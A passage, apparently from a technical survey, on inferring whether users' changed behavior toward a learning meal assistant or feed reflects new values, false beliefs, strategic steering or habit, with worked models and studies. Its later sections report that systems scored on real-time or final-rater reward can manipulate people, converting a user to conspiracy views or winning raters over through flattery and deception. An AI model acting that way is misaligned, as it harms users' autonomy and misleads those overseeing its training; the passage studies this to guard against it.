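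The same requirement applies to judging whether a system serves people well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training a system on people's preferences "is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation". An assistant can send customers dinners they accept even if its estimate of what they value is wrong.

### Present value plus the effect on the system

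In a structural model of the dinner customer, each choice depends on what the dish is worth to her tonight and on what she expects her answer to do to later menus. Measured as a change since before the launch, when her log-odds of accepting were 0, the model is

log-odds of accepting = v + h × b + w × T × q.

- v is how much more she likes spicy food than before.
- b is the rise in the chance she gives to a spicy dish being the healthier one, and h is what certainty about that would be worth to her.
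- q is the chance she gives to a refusal making her menu milder, T is the number of evenings she expects the milder menu to last, and w is how much more a varied menu is worth to her per evening than a mild one.

The dish's present value is v + h × b, and its expected effect on the assistant is w × T × q. With the figures used earlier, b is 0.5, h is 0.6 and q is 0.5. If T is 20 evenings and w is 0.04, the log-odds are 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, and she accepts 73% of spicy dishes.

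Her log reveals only the total of 1.0, as the non-identification results imply. Each term needs its own evidence and its own assumptions.

| Quantity | Evidence | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| h | Accurate health labels on randomly chosen dishes | Customers read and believe the labels |
| b and q | Survey answers, or the actual frequencies | Customers report their beliefs accurately, or their beliefs are correct |
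| w × T × q | Unrecorded sessions | Customers believe the promise, and their noise stays the same |
| v | Whatever remains | The model leaves out nothing else that changed |

Unrecorded sessions measure the product w × T × q but not its separate factors. The product is enough to predict the effect of changing only T. Shortening T from 20 evenings to five cuts steering from 0.4 to 0.1, as in the earlier countdown example, and the customer accepts 67%.

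The product of q and w isn't enough to predict acceptance if the company changes what a refusal does. Suppose one refusal now always makes the menu milder, and customers know it. If q was 0.5, steering doubles to 0.8 and the customer accepts 80%. If q was 0.25, w must have been 0.08 to give the same product, so steering rises to 1.6 and she accepts 90%. The company would need to know what customers believed before the change to choose between these predictions.

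### Diagnosis coding in US Medicare

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) presents a structural model for a case in which people adapt to an algorithm for money. Medicare, the US public health insurance system for residents aged 65 and over, contracts with private insurers and pays them using a publicly available formula based on the diagnoses they report for their enrollees. Some insurers report extra diagnoses to be paid more, an illegal practice called *upcoding* that costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. Government auditors can check only a few insurers, so they need to know which ones exaggerate most readily.

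#### The model and its limit

In the model, d* is the share of an insurer's enrollees who really have a diagnosis. The insurer chooses the share d that it reports to maximize

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*),

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the *gaming deterrence parameter*. An insurer with a high λ is reluctant to exaggerate. In the simplest case, where R(d) = d and c(x) = x², the best choice is

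d = d* + 1/(2λ).

The report is the truth plus an exaggeration, just as the dinner customer's acceptance rate reflects both what the dish is worth to her and her attempt to steer the system.

Auditors see the reported rate d but not the true rate d*, so a report gives only a lower limit for λ, the insurer's reluctance to game the system. If an insurer reports a rate of 10%, λ could be 5 if nobody has the diagnosis, 50 if 9% have it, or too large to measure if the report is accurate. In the simplest case, the lower limit is 1/(2d). Chang and colleagues prove that it is R′(d)/c′(d) whenever payments rise at a constant or falling rate and the cost of exaggerating rises at an increasing rate. This limit caps how willing the insurer can be to game the system, but it never shows that the insurer games at all.

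Ranking insurers by the limit can put them in the wrong order, as the paper's two-insurer example shows. The last row follows from the same formula.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the diagnosis | 5% | 12% |
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported share | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit for λ | 5 | 3.66 |
| Share it would report for insurer 1's enrollees | 10% | 6.7% |

Insurer 1 exaggerates by five percentage points and insurer 2 by less than two, but insurer 2 has the lower limit, so an auditor would suspect it first. The limit falls as the reported share rises, so this ranking always puts the insurer with the most diagnoses at the top, even if its enrollees are simply sicker.

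#### The ranking that can be recovered

The last row of the table gives the right order because it compares both insurers on the same people. Chang and colleagues prove that if two insurers covered the same population, the one that reported more diagnoses would have the lower λ. Auditors can't observe what both insurers would report for the same person, since each person has only one insurer, but they can estimate the difference. They train a model to predict a diagnosis from a person's characteristics and insurer, change only the insurer, and average the difference in the predictions. Repeating this for every pair of insurers ranks them but doesn't show how much any of them exaggerates.

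The method needs similar people in each insurer's population. It also needs the recorded characteristics to capture everything that affects both a person's choice of insurer and her true diagnosis.

In simulations with 20 insurers, Chang and colleagues counted how many of the five worst offenders an auditor would find with seven audits. The best version of their method found 86% on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual data points. The advantage depended on how much the populations differed, and the two methods did about equally well when the populations were alike. Ranking insurers by reported diagnoses did worse than choosing them at random when the populations differed most.

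Claims data from private insurers are hard to get, so the real-world test used Medicare claims and ranked US states by how readily their healthcare providers recorded a diagnosis. Medicare pays providers for each service, so they too may gain from recording more diagnoses. Chang and colleagues used data on 37,893 people with a Medicare claim in 2018 to predict who would have a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. They then compared the state ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare.

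Four of the five statistics most strongly associated with more apparent gaming measured how common for-profit providers were, which fits the suspicion that for-profit providers upcode more. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the other four weren't significant at the 5% level. Among 104 statistics with no real connection to the ranking, about five would be significant by chance, so the test provides little support for the method.

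#### What would break it

The most serious weakness is that the model counts every unexplained difference between insurers as gaming. For example, an insurer whose doctors test more people for diabetes will find more real cases. If the data don't record the extra testing, the model will attribute the extra cases to gaming. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores differences in the quality of care. They warn that it could lead to unfair accusations and suggest first running it alongside existing audits without acting on the results.

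The model also assumes that all insurers face the same payments and costs and that gaming always pushes reports upward. Both assumptions are doubtful for users of a feed or an assistant. A heavy user has more to gain from steering the system than an occasional one, and the Spotify user who skips his guilty pleasure makes his data understate how much he likes it.

The method would fail if the meal service used it to rank customers. The "truth" would be each customer's taste, which her age, address and order history don't determine, so the model would treat an unexplained love of chili as steering. The company could use the method more safely to compare designs. If it randomly assigns customers to two versions of the assistant that send the same dishes, the two groups start with similar tastes, and an early difference in acceptance suggests that one version gives customers more reason to steer.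 Over several months, the versions might also change tastes differently, and the comparison would no longer separate steering from changed tastes.

### Models of users who steer a feed

Upcoding benefits insurers at the government's expense, but steering a feed can benefit both the user and the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* models a platform that first commits to an algorithm and a user who knows exactly how it works and then decides how to behave. A strategic user chooses the behavior that brings her the greatest benefit once the platform has settled on an estimate of her preferences, minus the effort of departing from what she would do naturally. Unlike the model with a countdown of evenings, this one ignores how soon the benefit arrives, which implies that a platform can't stop people from steering just by waiting longer before it uses their data.

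The paper's example is a film service that sorts users into three types: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. It sends the horror fans 99% horror, and the people who click on anything half horror and half comedy. Suppose a user likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as someone who clicks on anything, and she likes half of what it sends. If she ignores the comedies she likes, she gets almost only horror and likes about 80% of it. The service also gains, because it earns a payoff from each click.

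The harm comes when the service reuses the data, for example to decide whether to send everyone an even mixture. Because the user never clicked on comedies, the service predicts that she will click on 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the films. But once everyone gets the same mixture, she no longer has a reason to ignore comedies, and she clicks on 50%.

The error can also reverse the decision. The paper proves that a platform can correctly predict its payoff under the current algorithm and expect to lose from showing less toxic content, when it would actually gain. This is the Lucas critique applied to a recommender, and checking the predictions against current data wouldn't reveal the problem. The paper also proves that adding a user type to the platform's model can lower its payoff, because a type that resembles how the user behaves when she is steering the algorithm can take away her means of steering.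 These results come from a simplified model and don't establish how often either problem occurs on real platforms.

#### Signaling to the service

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) first surveyed 100 US TikTok users, recruited through an online work platform, about how they interact with the app, to find out what a model should contain. About 60% said they act to influence their future feed. Around 30% said that in a private mode that didn't affect recommendations, they would watch more kinds of content, including videos they now avoid because these would "clog" their feed.

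The survey also asked which videos people would watch to get more sports videos. Most chose videos about beard cutting and weight loss, mainly because of the gender they associated with the content. A model that assumes users know how the algorithm works would not account for this, because people act on their beliefs about what the algorithm associates, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Haupt and colleagues then modeled the interaction as a *signaling game*, in which one side acts partly to inform the other. The service announces how it will turn viewing into recommendations, shows a mixture of videos during a trial period, and then settles on one type of video for each user. A user's payoff is her enjoyment during the trial plus the discounted value of later recommendations.

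In one of their examples, the service has majority, mainstream and minority videos. It recommends minority videos to anyone who watched a minority video during the trial or watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else. One user likes 90% of the mainstream and minority videos and none of the majority ones, and values the later recommendations twice as much as the trial.

Watching every mainstream video she likes would add 0.30 to her enjoyment of the trial, on average. It would also create a 19% chance that she watches a mainstream video but no minority one, in which case the service sends her majority videos. She would lose 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from that mistake, so her expected loss is about 0.35. She does better by skipping mainstream videos, and a service that takes her behavior literally records that she dislikes them. Her choice depends heavily on how much she values later recommendations.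 If she valued them only 1.5 times as much as the trial, the expected loss would be 0.26, and she would watch the mainstream videos she likes.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that such users watch minority videos they dislike to signal which group they belong to. Their example supports this less well, because under this rule a user gets minority videos just by avoiding the others, so she gains nothing from watching minority videos she dislikes. The survey is better evidence, since one respondent reported interacting with the types of content they wanted more of, even when they didn't love a particular video.

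They suggest that a service can use explicit feedback, such as likes, without working out how people strategize, because people can give it without watching anything. The music player experiment casts doubt on this, because participants changed their use of likes more than any other behavior. An explicit signal may be reliable evidence of what someone wants in her feed, but it is weaker evidence of how much she enjoyed the item.

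### People and robots that adapt to each other

People who work with a robot often want it to learn, and may exaggerate their actions to teach it. The robot then has to decide whether to read those actions literally or as lessons. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which reading is safer when the robot doesn't know which is correct.

Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely. It watches a person take the pavement to her goal.

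- A *literal* person simply takes a good route. If the grass is allowed, she is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. A robot that expects this concludes that the grass is off limits with a probability of two-thirds.
- A *pedagogic* person picks the route that teaches the robot most. If the grass is allowed, she walks on it to show that it is. A robot that expects this concludes from her choice of pavement that the grass is certainly off limits.

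If the person was acting literally, the second robot has inferred too much from a choice she may have made at random. If she was teaching, the first robot has reached the right conclusion but with too little confidence.

#### Why the literal reading is safer

Milli and Dragan model this as a game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. H₀ is a literal person and R₀ is the robot's best response to her. H₁ is a person who has adapted to R₀ by teaching it, and R₁ is the robot's best response to that. Writing U(H, R) for the payoff, they prove that

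U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows in one step. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with H₁. H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal robot with a teaching person therefore does at least as well as a teaching-aware robot with a literal person, whatever the task.

This is also a simple model of mutual adaptation, since each side can keep adjusting to the other. The worker at the assembly bench may first push the arm whenever it comes too close. Once she notices that one push slows it for the whole shift, she may push it once, early and hard. If the arm's software learns to predict this, it may start treating any push as strong evidence of what she wants for the entire shift, and she may become more careful about touching it. The same push then means something different on Friday than it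 did on Monday. In theory, each further round makes the pair better off if both sides keep up, but an arm that is one round ahead of the worker will infer too much from her actions.

Milli and Dragan tested the readings on routes that 60 people had drawn through small grid worlds. Each of three tile colors could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possibilities. Half of the data came from people who earned points only for their own route, and half from people who also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing it. Wrongly assuming that people were teaching led to significantly worse guesses than wrongly assuming that they weren't. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal reading did slightly better, though not significantly.

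Part of the reason is that people taught less consistently than the model assumed. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with this mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only some of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

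The result is a reason for a value learner not to correct for steering without good evidence of it. A user who steers has usually chosen her behavior expecting the system to take it literally, so a literal reading often gives her the feed she wanted. But the proof assumes that the user and the system want the same thing, which is more plausible for a robot arm than for a feed that earns money from engagement. The proof also concerns how well they do together, not whether the system can tell if her values have changed. If the company wants to know that, a literal reading will indicate a change whenever she steers.

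### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

As in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, an analyst who knows a person's goal can infer her beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first watch people do tasks with known goals and estimate how each person thinks the controls work. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer the person's goals in new tasks.

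The method uses the logit model from earlier, but replaces how the world really works with how the person believes it works. In the first stage, the analyst knows the rewards and searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely. If a player keeps overshooting a landing pad that the analyst knows she is aiming for, she probably underestimates the craft's momentum. An analyst who assumed that she understood the physics would conclude that she wanted to land somewhere else.

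One task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs, because a strange belief can explain any behavior on it. If the goal is always to reach the same landing pad, the person might believe that every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the behavior on all of them. They also restrict the beliefs to outcomes that could really occur.

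In simulations of people with mistaken beliefs, the two-stage method learned accurate rewards, while standard methods that assumed accurate beliefs learned the wrong rewards. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The software could then help by working out where a player expected their action to take the craft and choosing the action that would actually take it there.

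Users of an assistant rarely have such clear goals, but the meal service could set some. It could offer customers a small prize for getting a test version of the assistant to suggest only Thai dishes, and later only mild ones. If they decline all other dishes but ignore the star ratings, they probably think the assistant learns from refusals but not from ratings. The company could use these beliefs to estimate q in its model.

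Customers competing for a prize may think harder about the assistant than they do at dinner, so the task could exaggerate how much they normally steer it. Reddy and colleagues also assume that beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for an experienced player but not for someone still learning how a new assistant works. If the software always takes the craft where the player expected it to go, she never finds out that her beliefs were wrong. After months with such software, she may do worse on a machine that does exactly what she tells it.

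#### Estimating values and beliefs together

When no task has a known goal, an analyst can estimate values and beliefs at once by assuming that the beliefs are roughly accurate. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the rewards and beliefs that maximize

average log-probability of the person's actions + λ × average log-probability that her beliefs give to what actually happened.

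Here λ is the weight on accuracy and is unrelated to the gaming parameter. A large λ keeps the estimated beliefs close to reality, while a λ of zero allows any beliefs that fit the actions. Wei and colleagues explain that when λ is zero, the analyst can't tell a high reward from a falsely optimistic belief, and that their accuracy assumption reduces this problem "to some extent".

In tests on simulated robots, the method produced better controllers than earlier methods. This is useful evidence for copying an expert who understands her environment, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can recover the beliefs of ordinary users. The TikTok survey suggests that their beliefs about algorithms may be far from accurate.

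### Testing the model and its assumptions

A model with enough terms can fit nearly any log, so the company should test it on data left out of the fit. That data should come from a condition in which the competing explanations predict different behavior.

Suppose the company fits its model to customers who hear that their answers will shape the next 20 evenings and customers whose answers don't count. It leaves a third random group out of the fit and tells them that the assistant will forget each answer after five evenings. If customers are looking ahead, the model predicts that this group will accept 67% of spicy dishes. If they behave differently whenever they know that an AI is learning from them, however long it remembers, they will accept 73%. Distinguishing these rates takes about 830 independent choices per group. The strategic formula failed a similar test in the music player experiment,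 where people with nothing to gain reacted as strongly as the others.

Passing this test would support the steering term but not the split between taste and the health belief, since taste and the belief each predict the same behavior whether or not the assistant remembers. To test the split, the company has to set aside a condition that changes the belief, such as a group that gets the health correction.

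Accurate predictions also don't guarantee accurate estimates of what people want. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations of people whose goals are known, three with goal A and six with goal B.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. It gives action 2 a probability of one-third under either goal, so after seeing action 2 it still assigns the two goals equal probability. A second model wrongly gives action 2 a probability of two-thirds under goal B. It assigns the observed actions only a quarter of the probability that the first model does. But after seeing action 2, it gives goal B twice the probability of goal A, and two of the three people who took that action do have goal B. As a result, it gives the true goals a probability of 0.148, compared with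 0.125 for the first model. Its error happens to compensate for one that both models share, which is that they start with equal probabilities for the two goals when B is twice as common as A.

The company should therefore also check the model's estimates against people whose goals it knows, such as the customers competing for the Thai menu.

#### How the answer moves

Finally, the company should report how its estimate of the change in taste depends on each assumption. For the dinner customer, suppose the company has only her log, her survey answers and its estimates of h and w. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

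| Assumption | Health belief | Steering | Change in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| She never looks ahead | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| She knows that only 5% of refusals lead to a milder menu | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| She is certain that refusing makes the menu milder | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| She expects a milder menu to last 10 evenings | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Certainty about health is worth 0.4 to her, not 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
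| Her noise has fallen by a fifth since the company estimated h and w | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For the last row, the same acceptance rate corresponds to a total of only 0.8 on the original scale, which leaves 0.10 for taste.

Her taste for spicy food has risen under most of these assumptions, but the estimated rise varies sevenfold, and it becomes a small fall if she is certain that refusing has consequences. Her belief about refusals matters most, so the company should measure that first. Unrecorded sessions would help more than a better survey, because they measure the steering term as a whole. If they show that steering is worth 0.4, the company no longer needs to know how far ahead customers look, how likely they think a milder menu is or how long they expect it to last. Its estimate of the change in taste would then depend mainly on the value of the health belief and on whether the noise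 has changed.

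## Combining the tests and deciding whether to update the learned values

No single test covers every explanation, so the company has to run several and interpret the results together. It also has to decide what the assistant should do in the meantime, and whether the assistant should follow a change in values that it helped cause.

### A working order for the tests

Before launching the assistant, the meal service should set aside a holdout, survey customers about their tastes and beliefs, and save a copy of its estimates, because it can't do any of these later. If customers' behavior shifts after the launch, it can run the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

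1. *Check the logs.* An analyst can do this in a few days, and it rules out causes that have nothing to do with beliefs, strategy or values, such as a changed menu.
2. *Compare customers with the holdout.* This costs little if the holdout exists. If both groups shifted equally, the assistant probably isn't the cause, and steering is unlikely because customers on the fixed rotation have nothing to steer.
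3. *Ask customers.* A survey takes minutes per person. It rules out little by itself, because answers can be mistaken or strategic, but it shows which beliefs are worth testing.
4. *Run unrecorded sessions.* These test for steering. By the earlier calculations, they take two weeks and about 170 customers per group.
5. *Correct a false belief.* This can run in the same two weeks, with about 265 customers per group because the expected effect is smaller.
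6. *Turn off the learning for several months.* This is slow, and it makes the service worse for those customers, but it can reveal habit.
7. *Fit a structural model.* This is worthwhile when the company needs to know the size of each cause or wants to predict how customers will react to a new version.

The company can stop testing once the remaining explanations all call for the same action. For example, a change in taste and a true belief about vegetables are both reasons to send the spicy dishes, at least until the recipe changes.

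The table shows what each explanation predicts if acceptance of spicy dishes has risen and customers notice and believe what the company tells them.

| Test | Changed beliefs about the world | Strategic response | Changed values | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the holdout | Groups differ if the assistant changed the beliefs | Groups differ | Groups differ if the assistant changed the values | Groups differ if the habit formed under the assistant |
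| Repeat the survey | Belief answers shift, taste ratings don't | Customers expect refusals to have consequences, taste ratings don't shift | Taste ratings shift | Neither shifts |
| Ask what they would choose if unrecorded | Same choice | Different choice | Same choice | Unclear, as the question may make them reconsider |
| Run unrecorded sessions | No change | Acceptance falls | No change | No change at first |
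| Correct the false belief | Acceptance falls | No change, unless they steer because of the belief | No change | No change at first |
| Turn off the learning for months and say so | Lasts until new evidence arrives | Fades quickly | Lasts, perhaps weakening | Fades slowly |
| Shorten the assistant's memory and say so | No change | Acceptance falls | No change | No change at first |

Changed values and habit would produce the same results in a two-week trial, so only a longer trial, a survey or a comparison with new customers can distinguish them.

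### Two results that both point to values

Real results rarely show for certain which explanation is right, because some customers don't read the messages and others don't believe them. The company can allow for this with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each explanation before the test by the probability of the observed result if that explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

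The numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates from a study. Suppose the company thinks the main cause of the shift is strategy (50% probability), a false belief (30%) or changed values (20%). It runs unrecorded sessions, and acceptance doesn't fall. It then corrects the health belief, and acceptance still doesn't fall.

| | Strategy | Belief | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (assumed) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
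| Chance of no fall when unrecorded (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the unrecorded sessions | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| Chance of no fall when the belief is corrected (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both tests | 29% | 18% | 53% |

For the unrecorded sessions, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Their total is 0.55, so the probability of strategy falls to 0.10/0.55, or 18%. It rises to 29% after the correction, because that result counts mainly against the belief.

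Both results are what we would expect if values had changed, but there is still a 47% chance that something else is the main cause. Changed values started as the least likely of the three explanations, and each test was evidence against only one of the other two. If all three had started out equally likely, the probability that changed values were the main cause would have reached 69%.

The company could strengthen the existing tests. If it confirmed that customers had read and believed the promise, the chance of seeing no fall from strategic customers might be 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the probability that values changed would reach 68%. It could also add a different kind of evidence. Suppose taste ratings have risen since launch, and the chance of this is 0.8 if values changed and 0.3 otherwise. The probability that values changed then rises from 53% to 75%.

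The example leaves out habit, and including it changes the result. If habit starts at 10%, the other explanations shrink in proportion. If habit also predicts no fall in either test with probability 0.9, changed values end at 41% and habit at 23%. Repeating the same two tests would never separate these two explanations, because both predict the same results.

The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, though a shift often has several causes, as in the dinner trial. A probability of 53% is the chance that changed values are the main cause, not the share of the shift they produced.

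### What each mistake costs

The company can record a new taste that the customer doesn't have, or it can miss a real one. How much harm a wrong update does depends on why her behavior actually changed. If she is steering the assistant's choices, most of the harm comes later, when the company reuses the data. If she wrongly believes that a food has some benefit, the assistant sends her more and more of it.

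*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a person values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts. A system that has mistaken his belief for a value can't distinguish between these two options.

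If the company misses a real change, the customer keeps getting dinners that suit her old tastes. She may start exaggerating her answers to make the assistant notice, which makes her later behavior harder to interpret.

The company can turn the probabilities into a decision by assigning a loss to each of these mistakes. Suppose a wrong update has a loss of 1 if she is steering and 3 if she has a false belief, and missing a real change has a loss of 2. With the final probabilities above, the expected loss is 0.29 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 = 0.83 for updating and 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 for not updating, so the company should update. But if the false belief concerned an allergy and had a loss of 10, the expected loss of updating would be about 2.1, and the company should wait, even though a false belief is the least likely explanation.

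How to update the learned values also depends on why the behavior changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants they analyzed each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks, with six comparisons repeated throughout. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, though nobody was trying to influence them.

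About half of the participants tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should give more weight to their latest choices. Or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which it was, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

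### What a designer can do while unsure

*Keeping several hypotheses.* The assistant can store all three explanations with their probabilities and favor menus that are acceptable under each, such as one with both spicy and mild versions of the same curry. The customer's choices between the two versions would also provide new evidence. If the company later shortens the assistant's memory, the stored probabilities will show that the forecast depends on the 29% chance that she is steering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems change people's preferences, similarly recommends that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve her future options.

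One safeguard is to update the learned values slowly. *PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, limits how much any topic's weight can change in one round. When a reader turns to a new topic, the system enters an "observing" state and shifts the profile only after sustained evidence in a consistent direction. This filters out passing moods and stray clicks, but not patient steering, which looks like sustained interest.

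Slow updates also have a cost, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculated for a simple mathematical model. Each person has an assistant that closes a fraction λ of the gap between its picture of her values and her actual values at each step. If her values move steadily at speed v, the assistant's picture trails them by v/λ. The assistant also pulls her toward its outdated picture with strength α, while her circumstances pull her toward the values that would suit them, with strength w. In the long run, she trails those values by

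v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she trails by 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant had no influence on her. If the assistant updates at λ = 0.02 instead, she trails by 0.24. An assistant that learns slowly can therefore make people trail by more, in addition to lagging behind them itself.

The result comes from a model, not from data on people, and the model assumes that some set of values is best for the circumstances. The assistant in the model also sees people's values directly, so it can't misread their behavior. The model therefore includes the drawback of slow updates but leaves out their main benefit, which is protection against such misreadings.

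A system can ask people whether what it has learned about them is right. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender show users what it has learned, such as a liking for 1970s musicals. If a user says this is wrong, the system can treat the behavior that suggested it as an anomaly. Encouraging users to think before they answer may help. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences when prompted to consider trade-offs.

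Asking people is less useful when the system has made them like what it does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that giving users a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic AI systems didn't reduce their preference for sycophancy, and concludes that offering such options is unlikely to be enough.

The company can *go back to an earlier estimate* by restoring the copy it saved at launch. This makes sense if it finds that a fault in the assistant produced the shift, or if a customer says she doesn't want the assistant to go by her recent behavior. Restoring the copy changes only the estimate. If the customer really has come to love chili, the old estimate will be wrong from the first evening. If she is steering, the assistant will soon learn the same mistaken taste again unless the company changes how it interprets refusals.

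Keeping several hypotheses is the best default, because the company can still choose any of the other options later.

### When the system helped to change the values

Suppose the tests leave little doubt that customers like chili more than they used to, that the assistant caused the change (based on the holdout), and that neither beliefs nor steering explains it. The company still has to decide whether the assistant should serve the new taste or the old one, and it can't settle that by collecting more data about what happened.

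Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a framework for this question. Micah Carroll, its first author, also led the 2022 study that penalized recommenders for shifting simulated users' preferences. The framework, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has these parts:

- s is the state of the world and a is the system's action.
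- θ is the person's *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects how she judges an outcome.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the chances of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state. The system's actions can therefore change the person.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how good a step is as judged by someone in cognitive state θ, even if she was in a different state when it happened.

The last part allows a person to judge the same event differently at different times, so a designer has to specify which judgment counts at each step.

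Cognitive states include beliefs because methods that learn rewards from behavior mix beliefs and preferences together. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to treat a change in beliefs as a change in what someone wants, but they consider the two very difficult to separate. This is a reason to run the tests first, because if a customer is only misinformed, the company doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later selves.

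#### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he becomes his ordinary self again when they stop. Ordinary Bob values each step with the videos at −100 and each step without them at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values each step with the videos at 100 and each step without them at −100.

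Over ten steps, a system that scores each step by how Bob feels at the time gets −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 for showing him the videos every time and 10 × 10 = 100 for leaving him alone. So it will convert him, though he was strongly against it at the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts. The table shows what each would do if Bob starts as his ordinary self.

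| Rule | Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Left alone | Can't aim for anything better than that |
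| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but her preferences must develop as they would without the system | Left alone | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Left alone | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which state is correct |
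| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

Several common training methods resemble the riskier rules. Recommenders trained to maximize long-run engagement roughly follow the real-time reward rule. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers roughly follow the final reward rule. Carroll and colleagues connect that rule with flattery and deception, since a system can raise its score by winning over the person who rates it.

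Relying on initial preferences avoids this problem but creates others. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him that way. Retraining the system later may not help, because by then he will say he wants to stay as he is. Relying on initial preferences doesn't always preserve them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes someone who hates being a poet.

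The same example is a problem for natural shifts reward and privileged reward, since either may favor Derek's ambition. Myopic reward fails on clickbait, which pleases users now but leaves them disappointed with the service later, because a myopic system considers only the next step. Planning further ahead would take that disappointment into account, but it can also make influencing people worthwhile. Converting Bob takes a single step, but it is worthwhile only for a system that plans at least three steps ahead.

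*ParetoUD* ("Pareto unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if every reachable self considers it at least as good as doing nothing. It then excludes any policy if another allowed policy is better for at least one self and no worse for the others.

The dinner customer could be an easy case. Suppose the assistant can influence her tastes in only two ways, leaving her either indifferent between spicy and mild food or preferring spicy food. If she was indifferent before and prefers spicy food now, sending more spicy dishes is no worse for her earlier self and better for her present one, so ParetoUD allows it. If she used to avoid chili, her two selves disagree, and the rule may require the company to do nothing.

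#### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while tired but is glad of once she has energy. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't do both. ParetoUD does not nudge Diana.

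One could object that the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might include it, but they doubt anyone could collect everything relevant in practice. They point out that their own framework can represent people's preferences about how they change only indirectly.

### Preferences about preferences

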